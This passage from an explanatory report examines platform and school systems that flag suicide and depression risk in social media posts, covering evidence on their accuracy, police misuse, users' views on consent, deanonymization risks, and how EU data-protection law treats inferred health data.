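The company has mostly reported how often it takes this last step. *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (Rosen, 2017) reported more than 100 wellness checks in a month, and Card reported more than 1,000 in total by September 2018. Two months later, in MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018), Facebook's head of safety spoke of 3,500 reports in the past year, so the two totals may not count the same thing. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) reports more than 19,000 emergency referrals worldwide in 2025, or about 52 a day across Facebook and Instagram. None of these announcements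 reports what share of visits found someone in danger or what happened to the people afterwards.

Police in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh claim that their arrangement with Meta has saved more than 3,000 lives since 2023, according to Rediff's *UP Police-Meta Coordination Saves Life After Instagram Suicide Alert* (2026). In one case in June 2026, officers reached a 25-year-old man within eight minutes of an alert and took him to hospital. A response that fast could save a life, but the total probably includes people who would have survived without a visit.

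Facebook left the European Union out of the 2017 launch. *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe* (Mosseri, 2020) announced a partial version for the EU. The software could stop recommending a post about suicide or self-harm, or delete it if it clearly broke the rules, but it couldn't send the post to a reviewer while talks with regulators continued. A distressed person's post could therefore become harder for friends to find without anyone at the company reading it. In April 2022, Meta began sending such posts from the UK to reviewers, but still not those from the EU. Meta's current description of the system, *Suicide prevention*, says only that the technology helps people "in many countries".

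Meta is extending detection to private activity. It notifies parents who use Instagram's supervision tools if their teenager repeatedly searches for suicide or self-harm terms. Since July 2026, it has also alerted them when a teenager's conversation with its chatbot, Meta AI, suggests a risk. A person checks each flagged conversation first, and Meta alerts the parents even if the teenager's intent is ambiguous, accepting that some alerts will be unnecessary. A parent may be the best person to tell, but may also be part of the cause of the teenager's distress. Meta is also building a way to contact emergency services about chatbot conversations, including those of adults.

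### Monitoring students' posts

Two former university police chiefs launched Social Sentinel in 2015 to scan public posts for US schools and colleges. The company told clients that it compared more than a billion posts a day with its "language of harm". Navigate360 bought it in 2020 and later renamed the service Navigate360 Detect.

*The Black Box* (The Dallas Morning News, 2022) reviewed more than 4,200 posts that the service had flagged to four colleges between 2015 and 2019 and found no imminent, serious threat of violence or self-harm. The flagged posts included a Bible verse, a joke about Hamburger Helper and a tweet about a fishing tournament with a spear gun among the prizes. If the posts were typical, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 flag in 1,400 concerned such a threat.

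That standard would exclude a student who was depressed but in no immediate danger, and some schools said alerts had led them to students with mental health problems. One school superintendent told WBUR (2018) that such an alert had shown early on that the service was useful. But an administrator at North Carolina A&T estimated that 90% of the service's alerts there were false positives, and the police chief at the University of North Texas, who defended the service, said 99.9% of alerts needed no action.

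The reporters asked 38 colleges for cases in which the service had helped prevent a suicide or shooting, and none could identify a student whose life it had saved. A former police chief at Florida State University had publicly credited it with saving one student, but the university would not answer questions about the incident. Navigate360's chief executive said that school staff and police had stopped children from killing themselves, but did not give a specific example from a college. The company called the newspaper's findings inaccurate and outdated.

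Staff can also stop reading alerts when they receive too many. Kennesaw State University viewed only 34% of the alerts it received between April and September 2020, so it would have missed any real emergency among the rest.

Other schools monitor what students do on school laptops, which isn't public. Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides* (2024) describes a Missouri school district where alerts took up about a quarter of the counselling director's working hours and a third of the other counsellors' time, leaving less time for students who asked for help. The director still found it hard to switch the system off, even in the summer holidays, because a student might die.

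### Contacting the person who posted

Researchers in China tried a gentler response by writing privately to the person who had posted. In *Proactive Suicide Prevention Online (PSPO)*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) studied comments on the last post of a Weibo user who had died by suicide in 2012. Her page had become a place where people shared suicidal thoughts. Five psychology postgraduates labelled 27,007 comments from April 2017 to train a classifier, and about 10% of these comments expressed suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

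Over the next year, the classifier flagged 24,727 comments by 12,486 users. The team sent each user a message with words of encouragement, hotline and hospital details, a questionnaire and an offer to chat with a trained counsellor. About 44% responded in some way, and 2,321 people replied to the message itself. Nearly all of those conversations lasted five days or less.

The questionnaire received 1,403 valid responses. The average PHQ-9 score was 17.4, in the moderately severe range, and 90% of respondents reported thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. The flags therefore seem to have been mostly right for the people who answered. But only 11% of those contacted did so, and people in distress may have been more willing to answer. People in distress were also unusually common on the page, so the same classifier would produce far more false flags on Weibo as a whole.

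About 69% of respondents rated the unsolicited help as acceptable, counting everyone who chose the midpoint of the seven-point scale. The average rating was 4.35, barely above the midpoint.

Too few people answered for the team to repeat the PHQ-9 a month later. Instead, it compared the posts of 2,031 users before and after the contact. Words about death fell from 0.37% to 0.31% of all words, while the increase in words about the future was too small to show at two decimal places. The comparison had no control group, and the team had picked these users because they had just written about suicide, so their language would probably have become less extreme anyway.

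### Testing the response in a randomised trial

Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock ran a randomised trial on Koko, an app where people share problems and help each other manage negative emotions (*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, 2019). A classifier flagged posts that suggested a crisis, including suicide, self-harm and abuse by someone else. Three moderators reviewed any post the classifier was unsure about. In the team's tests, 90% of the classifier's flags were correct, but it missed 36% of the crisis posts.

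Koko showed all 1,580 flagged users a list of crisis services. It also asked those in the treatment group how likely they were to use one, and only 22% said "very likely". The rest could choose from a menu of common worries and read a short reply to each. For example, people who feared a helpline would call the police could read that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

Koko sent follow-up questions five hours later.

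| | List only | List plus the extra questions and replies |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged users | 805 | 775 |
| Answered the follow-up | 327 | 325 |
| Said they had used a crisis service | 130 | 159 |
| Share of those who answered | 39.8% | 48.9% |
| Share of all flagged users | 16.1% | 20.5% |

The last row assumes that nobody who ignored the follow-up had used a service. If so, Koko would need to show the extra material to about 23 flagged people for one more to use a service. That is a respectable result for a few automated messages, but the trial measured only what people said they had done within hours, not whether they felt better or harmed themselves later. Morris also co-founded Koko.

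Both groups were flagged and received the list, so the trial tested a way of presenting help rather than the value of flagging people. To test that value, researchers would have to compare flagged users whom the platform contacts with similar users it does not contact, which is ethically difficult if some may be suicidal.

The trial also shows how hard it is to know whether a flag is wrong. About a third of the flagged users did not say they were in crisis. Roughly half of these said Koko had misclassified them, and the others said they had been writing about someone else. Yet among the users who said they had been misclassified and who answered the follow-up, 41% said they had used a crisis service. Some had probably denied a real crisis, perhaps because they feared what would happen if they admitted it.

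Newer studies have mostly tested help for people who sought it out. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) describes the design of a trial of a similar intervention for visitors to the Dutch suicide helpline's website. About 3,800 people a month take the site's anonymous self-test and 70% of them score high for suicidal thoughts, but fewer than 10% visit the page about contacting the helpline. If so few people who chose to take a suicide test follow the link, a platform can't expect much from showing a helpline number to someone who didn't ask for it.

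Longer self-help activities may help more than a link. *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* examined short activities that Koko offered through the social network Tumblr. It cites a randomised trial of 2,452 adolescents in which a 20- to 30-minute online session did better than a comparison session. The trial is encouraging evidence about what to offer someone after a flag, but it did not test flagging either.

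Koko's later research also drew criticism. Experts interviewed by Motherboard objected that the company had run an experiment on at-risk users without asking for their consent, and one called it "inexcusable". Morris replied that asking might have discouraged people from taking part, and that social media companies weren't doing enough for users at risk.

### Uses against people's interests

The best-documented misuse of these tools involves the police. The Dallas Morning News' *Tracked* (2022) draws on thousands of pages of emails and contracts from colleges that used Social Sentinel. Kennesaw State's police used it in 2017 to follow people planning to protest at a senator's town hall. Police at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill used it a year later during protests over a Confederate statue. The company said publicly its service wasn't a surveillance tool, but its representatives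 had promoted it to universities as a way of "forestalling" protests. Its chief executive said in 2022 that the service could not monitor protests.

None of those searches concerned anyone's mood, but they show how easily a college can put a tool bought for suicide prevention to another use. Ryan Calo, a law professor, raised the same worry when Facebook launched its system. He suggested in a Reuters report carried by Fortune (2017) that a company that starts scanning for one purpose may later scan for others.

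None of the known cases in advertising and insurance involved using a depression flag against someone. In 2017, the newspaper The Australian reported that Facebook had told advertisers in a leaked document that it could detect when teenagers felt "worthless" or "insecure". Facebook said it did not offer tools for targeting people by emotional state. In 2016, the British insurer Admiral planned to base discounts for new drivers partly on their Facebook posts, but Facebook blocked the plan. Admiral was looking for signs of careful driving, such as being well organised, rather than signs of depression.

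People fear that employers will use depression flags to screen job applicants, but there is no record of this in any of these cases. An employer could do it secretly with public posts, and a rejected applicant would probably never find out, which would also make the practice hard to document.

### How wrong and correct flags can do harm

A wrong flag can lead to a police visit. The Ringer's *The New Era of Suicide Prevention* (2017) reports that officers came to Alicia Raimundo's hotel room after she posted Billy Talent lyrics on Facebook. They took away her sharp objects and stayed for two hours. She had attempted suicide years earlier but wasn't struggling that day. An acquaintance had reported the post, but an algorithm that misread the lyrics could have led to the same visit.

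Even a quiet message may do harm. Nock, one of the researchers on the Koko trial, also uses machine learning to find people at risk of suicide from their health records, and most of his predictions are false positives. In a report by Michigan Public (2023), he asked whether a warning about suicide risk might harm people who were never at risk.

Sometimes nobody can tell afterwards whether a flag was right. The New York Times reported on a woman who had posted that she was walking home and intended to kill herself. Facebook called the police, and an officer found her. She denied having suicidal thoughts, but he told her she had to go to a hospital, voluntarily or in custody. He may have prevented a death or forced a psychiatric evaluation on someone who didn't need one. Mental health experts quoted in Techdirt's *The Internet Giant's Dilemma* (2019) feared that such calls could also lead to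 arrests or even trigger a suicide.

A flag can correctly identify distress and still lead to a harmful response. Robbie Robinson, a football player at Arizona State University, became depressed, left the team and tweeted about his frustrations. A member of the athletics staff told the campus police, who entered his details into Social Sentinel. The service then alerted the police to his tweet about once trying to get a gun and wanting to "spray the stadium up". More than 60 officers surrounded the apartment where he was staying. They found no gun, and Robinson spent nearly seven months in jail before pleading guilty to a lesser felony and a misdemeanour.

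Robinson later said he had been describing past suicidal thoughts and that the police had misunderstood him, partly because he is Black. Most people who read that tweet would have thought someone needed to check on him, but he was unwell and the first people to respond were carrying rifles. The Dallas Morning News cites a 2015 analysis which found that more than a quarter of people shot dead by US police were in a mental health crisis.

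The possibility of a police visit can also stop people from seeking help. In the Koko trial, 42.5% of the reluctant users who were asked about barriers did not want anyone to call the police. If people learn that a post can bring officers to their home, some will presumably stop posting about how they feel. Their friends would then know less about how they are doing, and the detector would have fewer relevant posts to analyze.

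Police powers vary by country. *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* describes how a Facebook alert in 2018 sent Mumbai police to the home of a 21-year-old man who had posted a suicide note. Indian law allows officers to start involuntary psychiatric treatment in such a case. A platform that sends flags worldwide therefore can't know exactly what each one will lead to.

### The case for acting

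Doing nothing also has a downside, because many people in distress don't ask for help. Of the Weibo users who gave valid answers, 66% had never had psychological treatment, and just over half had not sought help from anyone, including friends and family. A service that waited for these users to get in touch would miss most of them.

Waiting for friends to report a post isn't enough either. In the United States, software detected more than 80% of the accounts that Facebook and Instagram referred to local organisations and emergency services between August and October 2020. Friends might have reported some of those posts later, but in an emergency a delay can be fatal. There are also too many posts for people to read. John Draper, a former director of a US suicide helpline, told Motherboard that having a human respond to everyone in crisis online, at any hour, is "just not possible".

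These arguments are strongest for suicide threats, where a missed case can mean a death within hours. With depression there is usually time for a gentler response, and detectors are often less reliable. The questionnaire-based Twitter classifier discussed earlier would wrongly flag about eight people for each depressed person it found. Privately offering all nine optional help might be reasonable if the message didn't tell them they were depressed, but sending the police to all nine would not be.

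Platforms can also offer help without inferring anything about a person's health. Meta shows a message of support to anyone who searches for terms related to suicide or self-harm, whatever their reason. This can reach people whose posts a detector would never flag, but only if they search for those terms.

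## Consent and privacy: what users say and how easily they are identified

Samaritans Radar closed after Twitter users objected that it analysed their tweets without their consent. Most researchers who study depression in social media posts don't ask for consent either. Of the 75 studies that Chancellor and De Choudhury reviewed, only 14 gave screening questionnaires to participants who had consented. Many of the others used posts by people who probably never found out that their posts were being studied.

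### Two views of a public post

Many Twitter users think anyone may study public posts without asking. In focus groups described in *Ethical issues in using Twitter for population-level depression monitoring* (Mikal, Hurst and Conway, 2016), participants said that Twitter is free, that its users know it is public, and that anyone who dislikes this can make their account private or leave. One said that people who keep posting online are agreeing to have their data "combed through". Another compared health monitoring to fluoride in tap water, which individuals don't choose but which does more good than harm.

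US research rules mainly cover studies in which researchers interact with people or use identifiable private information, and many university ethics boards decide that collecting public posts does neither. *Identifying and Understanding Communities Using Twitter to Connect About Depression* collected 104 tweets that carried both a location and the hashtag #MyDepressionLooksLike. Michigan State University's board ruled that this was not research on human subjects, though many of the tweets presumably described their writers' own illness.

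The other view is that a public setting determines who can read a post, but not what readers may do with it. Fiesler, who studies online ethics, argues in How We Get To Next's *Together in Public* that some of her colleagues are wrong to care only about whether data is public. People write for an audience they have in mind, usually a small one. One of the focus group participants said that his tweeting is not the same as Beyoncé tweeting. *Privacy in Public?* (2023) adds that posts are permanent and searchable, so someone can always reinterpret them in a later context.

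A program can also infer health information that a person never posted. Someone who tweets about being awake at 4 a.m. has told the public about a bad night, but a program can combine that tweet with a year of others and classify the person as depressed. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about conversations with chatbots, that a model can infer more than people choose to disclose.

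Drawing conclusions about a million strangers and storing the results is different from what an attentive friend does, though a defender of the first view could reply that the friend might draw the same conclusion from the same tweets. The conclusions are often wrong, but an employer who believed a false one could still turn the person down.

More data doesn't necessarily prevent such mistakes. In *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models the private Instagram messages of 80 adolescents with a history of depression or suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The models often treated supportive messages as evidence that the adolescent felt supported, even when the adolescent's questionnaire answers indicated otherwise.

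### Group estimates and individual flags

Mikal and colleagues held five focus groups in 2015 with 26 Twitter users, 16 of whom reported a diagnosis of depression. Most accepted using tweets to estimate how common depression is, provided the results were anonymous and covered large groups. Two people called even this "creepy". When the researchers asked what such a word meant, participants mostly talked about someone singling out individuals. One woman with a history of depression said that if an algorithm told her she seemed low, she might feel even lower.

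The participants were open to some kinds of individual monitoring. Some thought software might notice distress that friends ignore, and one man admitted that he unfollows people who post that their life is terrible. Most liked the idea of a psychiatrist following a patient's tweets between appointments, with the patient's consent. Two participants said they never knew how to answer when a therapist asked how long they had felt a certain way, and one thought a graph of his moods would help. They therefore objected mainly to being flagged without their consent and having the results go to people they hadn't chosen.

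The discussions also weaken the idea that posting in public amounts to consent. Several participants thought that hardly anyone would see their tweets, or that nobody could find old ones because the website doesn't scroll back that far. Mikal and colleagues suggest that people who understand little about the internet may be the least likely to protect their posts. If so, researchers who rely on implied consent can most easily collect posts from people who don't understand what they are consenting to.

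These were small groups, mostly young men from one part of the western United States who had answered an advertisement on Reddit. They show what kinds of objection people raise, but not how common each one is.

### Support in principle, reluctance in practice

In *Public Opinions on Using Social Media Content to Identify Users With Depression*, Ford, Curlewis and colleagues (2019) surveyed 183 social media users in the UK about software that would look for depression in Facebook posts so that mental health services could advertise to the people it found. Assuming it worked well, 60% supported the idea, but only 44% would consent to an analysis of their own posts, and 15% would be comfortable if it happened without their explicit consent. At least a quarter of the supporters, therefore, would not consent to having their own posts analysed.

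The advertiser's identity made little difference to respondents' comfort. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral, comfort averaged 2.79 if the advertiser was a mental health charity and 2.44 if it was a business. Respondents agreed that the software could find people who struggle to seek help (3.58), but they agreed more strongly that it might "out" people as depressed (3.73) and that they would worry about their privacy (3.91).

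They were also less comfortable with a human analysing their posts (2.25) than with an algorithm (2.68). This creates a difficulty for platforms, which usually rely on human reviewers to catch false alarms.

The survey may overstate the opposition. It was open in March 2018, when the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook data broke. It was also about Facebook, where 75% of respondents said they described their state of mind to friends only and 11% said they did so publicly. People might object less to the use of their tweets. Because mental health charities had advertised the survey, 62% of respondents had experienced depressive symptoms serious enough to make them consider seeking help. Those respondents were somewhat less willing to consent than the others (41% against 53%), but the difference could be due to chance.

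### What makes people uncomfortable

In a 2016 survey, Fiesler and her collaborator Nicholas Proferes asked 268 people with public Twitter accounts about research in general. They recruited the participants through a website for small paid tasks. About 61% hadn't known that researchers use tweets, and 65% thought researchers shouldn't be able to do so without permission. Yet if a university researcher asked to use one of their tweets, 53% would agree and only 14% would refuse; the rest said it would depend. Many people apparently want to be asked, even if they would then agree. A teenager interviewed for *#BeSeen*, a UK study of young people's views on sharing self-harm images, expressed a similar view: "They need to ask first. If they ask, I wouldn't mind."

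The details of a study had a large effect on how people felt about it:

| What researchers do | Somewhat or very uncomfortable |
|---|---|
| Have a program analyse the tweet, with no human reading it | 17% |
| Analyse the tweet along with millions of others | 21% |
| Quote the tweet anonymously | 26% |
| Read the tweet themselves | 37% |
| Analyse the tweet along with a few dozen others | 47% |
| Use the person's entire Twitter history | 49% |
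| Also analyse profile details such as location and username | 55% |
| Quote the tweet with the username | 56% |
| Use a tweet that the person later deleted | 64% |
| Never tell the person | 67% |

Population monitoring resembles the first two rows, except that people are seldom told about it. User-level detection requires a person's posting history, which about half the respondents disliked. Researchers who want to check the labels also have to read some of that history.

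Attitudes to depression research could well be less favourable than the survey found. Its examples of research were about topics such as social groups and the stock market, not illness. The results also leave out 100 people whose main account was protected, who were less favourable throughout.

### Newer surveys

Many young people are also wary of research that uses their social media posts. *Exploring the Views of Young People* (Dekel, Marchant and colleagues, 2025) reports on 1,765 people in the UK aged 16 to 24, of whom 82% had harmed themselves at some point. When asked about such research in 2019 and 2020, 39% responded negatively and another 33% would accept it only under certain conditions. By contrast, 92% were happy for researchers to link their questionnaire answers to anonymised health records. Some considered their posts more personal than their medical data, and several doubted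 that anyone could anonymise a photo of their face.

About 80% of respondents trusted mental health charities to hold mental health data, 79% trusted the National Health Service and 73% trusted universities. Private companies were among the least trusted. Since 88% of respondents were female and half were 16, the exact figures may not hold for young people in general.

A more recent survey found much more willingness to share a different kind of data. Derksen, Ramasawmy and colleagues (2026), in *Willingness to Share Internet Use Data for Research on Early Disease Detection*, surveyed 2,390 UK adults in July 2025. Of the 797 asked about depression, 74% said they would share internet use data, such as their search history, for research on detecting it early. People who had experienced depression were more willing than others (80% versus 72%).

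The difference from the 44% in Ford and colleagues' survey doesn't mean that attitudes have softened, because the newer survey asked about medical research instead of advertising and didn't ask about social media posts. Its participants also belonged to a panel that rewards members for answering surveys, so they may be unusually willing to trade information. Many didn't know what they were agreeing to share, since 44% of them wrongly thought that internet use data included the content of their emails.

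### Tracing quoted tweets

Researchers often quote a tweet without the username, but searching for its words online can reveal who wrote it. Ayers, Caputi and colleagues (2018), in *Don't quote me*, examined 112 health papers from 2015 and 2016 that analysed tweets. Of these, 81 quoted at least one tweet, and the team found at least one of the quoted users in 68 of the 81 (84%) by searching for the text. Usernames appeared in 23 papers. Only one paper reported getting consent to reveal anyone's identity.

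The 84% is a share of papers, not tweets, so a paper with many quotations had many chances to fail. The papers covered various health topics, but the risk is clearly greater when the quotation is an example of depression. Writers also lose control of a tweet once a journal publishes it, because deleting the tweet doesn't remove the quotation.

Ayers and colleagues go a little too far when they say that quotations add no scientific value, since all the papers drew conclusions about populations. Readers need examples to judge what annotators counted as a depressive symptom, though invented or reworded ones would usually do.

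*#WhyWeTweetMH*, a 2017 study of why people discuss mental health problems on Twitter, removed usernames before the analysis and paraphrased tweets for publication. Paraphrasing stops readers from finding a tweet by searching for its exact words, but it keeps facts that can identify the person. For example, if someone tweeted about being signed off work the week after their twin's wedding, their colleagues would recognise them however the tweet was worded.

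### Identifying people from their posting history

Removing names offers even less protection when a dataset contains years of someone's posts. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could identify people from such histories. They used 338 people on the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. The system correctly identified 226 of them (67%) and named the wrong person for 25. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. A skilled investigator could use the same clues but might need hours per person.

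Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these people were easier to identify than most, because someone who links to their LinkedIn profile isn't trying to hide. The system identified between 25% and 52% of the people in two smaller sets of Reddit users. In a harder test, it had to match the same people across different film forums on Reddit. When set so that 99% of its matches were correct, it found only 2.8% of these people.

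Identifying even 2.8% of the 9,210 diagnosed users in the Reddit dataset RSDD would expose about 260 people. The true rate for RSDD could be much higher or lower, since nobody in this study tried to identify people in a depression dataset. Wrong matches would also cause harm by attaching a stranger's diagnosis to someone who may never have been depressed.

Researchers who release such datasets therefore can't promise anonymity just by deleting usernames. They could share posts only with people who sign an agreement not to identify anyone, but this wouldn't protect posts that are still online.

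### What researchers report about ethics

Tang and colleagues found that fewer than 12% of the 67 recent depression studies they reviewed reported approval from an ethics board. Only 36% described privacy safeguards, such as anonymising the data or following the platform's rules. Studies that did better on these points had no detectable loss of accuracy, so concern about model performance is a weak reason to skip ethics approval or privacy safeguards.

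Researchers may have consulted an ethics board even if their paper doesn't mention it. Some teams reuse old datasets, and some boards decide public posts are outside their remit. In the older sample collected by Ayers and colleagues, 40% of papers mentioned ethical review, but more than half of those reported that the board had exempted the study. *A Taxonomy of Ethical Tensions in Inferring Mental Health States* (Chancellor, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2019) lists the gap between ethics committees and social media research as one of the field's three main areas of tension.

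Researchers have proposed their own rules to fill this gap. Benton, Coppersmith and Dredze wrote ethical protocols for social media health research in 2017. In the study of quoted tweets, Dredze and colleagues argued that social media users deserve the same protection as any other research participant. They proposed that authors report only group results, and that journals reject papers that could reveal someone's identity unless this is scientifically necessary and the person has agreed. They also proposed that ethics boards check for these risks even when the posts are public.

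Fiesler and Proferes' results suggest going further and telling people, since 80% of their respondents wanted to know if a researcher used their tweet. Researchers could then remove the tweets of anyone who objected. This is harder in depression research than elsewhere, because telling people that their tweets are in a study of depressed users also tells them that a stranger thinks they are depressed, which is what the woman in the focus group feared.

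### What it costs to ask first

In data donation, participants download their own data from a platform and give it to researchers. This makes the donor's consent clear and validated labels easier to collect, but most people drop out.

*Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* compared what people said about sharing their data with what they did. Of 769 panel members who could have donated social media data in 2023, 62% consented but only 21% donated, which is still high for this kind of research. In *Linking Individual-Level Facebook Posts With Psychological and Health Data*, researchers invited 309 women from a long-running health study to share their Facebook posts. Fifty-two agreed, and three tried to transfer the data. The team fixed a technical fault, simplified the instructions and wrote again to 49 women who had agreed, but received nothing more.

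To get 1,000 donors, researchers would need to invite about 4,800 people at the first study's rate and about 100,000 at the second's. Surveys that ask whether people would share their data, like the one that found 74% willing, are therefore a poor guide to how many would actually share it.

Data donors may also differ from non-donors, but few studies have checked, according to *Data Donation as a Method to Measure Physical Activity in Older Adults*. One found that donors used Facebook about as often as non-donors, while another found that heavier social media users and people interested in politics were more likely to donate. Volunteers for health research also tend to be more health-conscious than average.

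Depressed people could be underrepresented or overrepresented among donors. Downloading an archive takes energy, which depressed people often lack, but people who have been depressed may care more about the research. Suppose 8% of a population is depressed and depressed people are half as likely as others to donate. Among 1,000 donors, about 42 would be depressed instead of 80. A detector trained on these donors' data would have few examples of depression to learn from, and an estimate of how common depression is would be about half the true figure.

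Researchers can get more depressed donors by recruiting where depression is common. Ding and colleagues drew on a study that deliberately included many adolescents at high risk of suicidal behaviour. They had questionnaire records for 237 adolescents and donated Instagram messages from 103, and 80 remained after they matched the two sources. That is a very small sample, although those 80 supplied about 2.4 million messages. The archives also include messages from the donors' friends and relatives, so even opt-in donation doesn't get the consent of everyone whose words are in the data.

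## What law and platform rules say about inferring depression

Suppose a company that has no contact with the people it scans runs a detector like those described above on public posts and stores "probably depressed" next to the names of the accounts it flags. In the EU, storing that label is probably illegal in itself. In most of the United States, the legal risk depends more on who gets the list and what they do with it.

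### Why the label is health data in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also applies to foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU. Its Article 9, *Processing of special categories of personal data*, prohibits the use of "data concerning health" unless an exception applies. The UK kept this article when it left the EU.

The company may hold health data even if nobody told it about an illness. In 2022, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in case C-184/20 that personal data counts as sensitive if sensitive information can be deduced from it. In that case, a Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, and an ethics commission published most of each declaration online. The declarations didn't mention anyone's sexual orientation, but a reader could deduce it from the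 name of a spouse or partner.

Article 9 covers data "revealing" political opinions but data "concerning" health or sexual orientation, which could imply that the second group requires a more direct link to the sensitive fact. The Court rejected this narrow reading, partly because the GDPR elsewhere defines health data as data that "reveal" something about a person's physical or mental health. Article 9 therefore also protects data from which someone can deduce a sensitive fact.

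The prohibition applies even if the revealed information is false. The Court of Justice held this in *Meta Platforms Inc and Others v Bundeskartellamt* (2023, case C-252/21), which concerned Facebook's practice of linking people's accounts to their visits to other websites. The court also held that it doesn't matter whether the company was trying to find the information out. In the worked example earlier, about nine in ten of the weaker Twitter classifier's flags were wrong, and the people wrongly flagged have the same protection as those flagged correctly.

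In a case about medicines sold online, Advocate General Szpunar, one of the Court's advisers, proposed a narrower test, under which data would count as health data only if they supported a conclusion about someone's health with a certain degree of certainty. An order for medicine might not meet that test, because people often buy medicines to keep in a cupboard or to give to someone else. The Court did not follow him, according to Härting's *The handling of sensitive data in online shops*. Under his test, the less accurate a depression detector was, the easier it would have been to argue that its flags weren't health data.

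Lawyers can still disagree about whether the posts themselves are health data. If every post from which someone could deduce an illness counts, a tweet about a bad night's sleep is health data for anyone who stores it. Under the ruling in the Facebook case, when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time, the prohibition covers the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item. A year of someone's posts will usually contain at least one, such as a mention of a parent's operation, so the company may be breaking the rules by collecting the posts, even before it runs its detector.

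### When a post is "manifestly made public"

The company's most obvious defence is an exception in Article 9 for data that a person has "manifestly made public". The Court reads this strictly and requires the person to have intended, "explicitly and by a clear affirmative action", to make the data available to everyone. Where a service has privacy settings, the person must have chosen the public option with full knowledge of the facts.

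That case was about website visits and "Like" buttons, so applying it to posts takes some interpretation. Someone who tweets "I was diagnosed with depression" from an account they know to be public has probably made the diagnosis public, but tweeting about a bad night doesn't make a depressive disorder public. The exception also doesn't cover information about other people, such as a post about a friend's depression.

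Whether an ordinary public account meets the standard is debatable. Accounts on X are public unless the user changes the setting, and keeping the default is a weak form of affirmative action. Some of the focus group participants mentioned earlier believed that nobody could find their old tweets, so it is hard to say they chose with full knowledge of the facts.

Disclosing something in public does not by itself allow a company to process a person's other data on the same subject. Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. In *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024), the Court held that this did not allow Meta to process other data about his orientation, such as data from partner websites, to show him personalised advertising. SCL's *Court of Justice rules in another case brought by Max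 Schrems* reports that the Court left the Austrian judges to decide whether the statement itself was manifestly public.

By analogy, a disclosed diagnosis wouldn't entitle the company to search years of someone's posts for further symptoms. The company could reply that Schrems's case concerned advertising and data from outside the platform, while it uses only public posts. That difference is real, but it helps the company only with people who have disclosed a diagnosis, and a detector is least needed for them.

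Even if an exception applied, the company would also need a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. Without consent, it would probably rely on its "legitimate interests". In the Facebook case, the Court required the operator to have told users what the interest was, to process only the data strictly necessary for it, and to show that users' rights did not outweigh it. A company that secretly labels strangers would fail the first condition.

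A company that infers depression may still face the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions even if it leaves the decision to a client. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling on credit scores, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the client relies on it heavily. The restrictions are tighter when these decisions use health data. If an insurer rejected everyone on a company's list of people flagged as depressed, the company could share responsibility.

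The company may therefore ask people for explicit consent and analyse the posts of those who agree. If it builds the list without asking, it risks fines of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The UK regulator's doubts about Samaritans Radar, a charity's free service, suggest that good intentions wouldn't make up for the lack of consent.

### The research exemption

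Article 9 of the GDPR has a separate exception for scientific research and statistics. It requires a basis in EU or national law and the safeguards in Article 89(1) (quoted in Muratoğlu, Aslan and colleagues, 2021). These safeguards include using no more data than necessary and, where possible, data that don't identify anyone. A researcher therefore can't rely on the GDPR alone, and a study lawful in one member state may need a different justification in another.

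A university that estimates monthly rates of depression from millions of posts could fit this exception, particularly if it deletes usernames early and publishes only totals. The company's list is much harder to defend, because research rarely requires a permanent record that a named person is depressed. The research provisions in UK law don't cover processing data to support decisions about a particular person, except in approved medical research.

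The company could also try calling itself a research organisation. Commercial research isn't excluded, so the dispute would be about what the company does. A June 2026 draft of the Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) lists relevant factors, including a systematic method, ethical standards, independence and a contribution to society's general knowledge. It allows for research results that serve private interests. A company that published its methods and error rates would have a better case than one that sold flags and kept everything else secret, but it would still need a reason to keep the names.

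### Proposals to change the EU rules

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. According to Gibson Dunn's *EU Digital Omnibus Package* (2025), a leaked draft would have limited the extra protection for sensitive data to data that "directly reveal" health or another sensitive trait. It would have left out inferred characteristics, which would have helped companies that infer depression from users' posts.

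The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025) illustrated the effect with a courier company that tracks its employees' work phones. The company notices that one employee often visits a health clinic at lunchtime and infers an illness. Under the leaked draft, that inference would have lost its special protection, and the employer could have kept it for use in decisions about promotion. The same would apply to an inference from posts about sleepless nights.

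The Commission dropped this change before publishing its proposal, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*. Anu Talus, who chairs the European Data Protection Board, said she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*). The published version still contained a new definition of scientific research and a new exception for sensitive data in AI development.

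The Council, which represents the member states' governments, has since removed more of the proposed changes. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early compromise text had dropped the changes to the definitions of personal data and scientific research, and to the rules on automated decisions. The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, this position keeps the existing definition of personal data but would allow some use of sensitive data in AI training, with safeguards.

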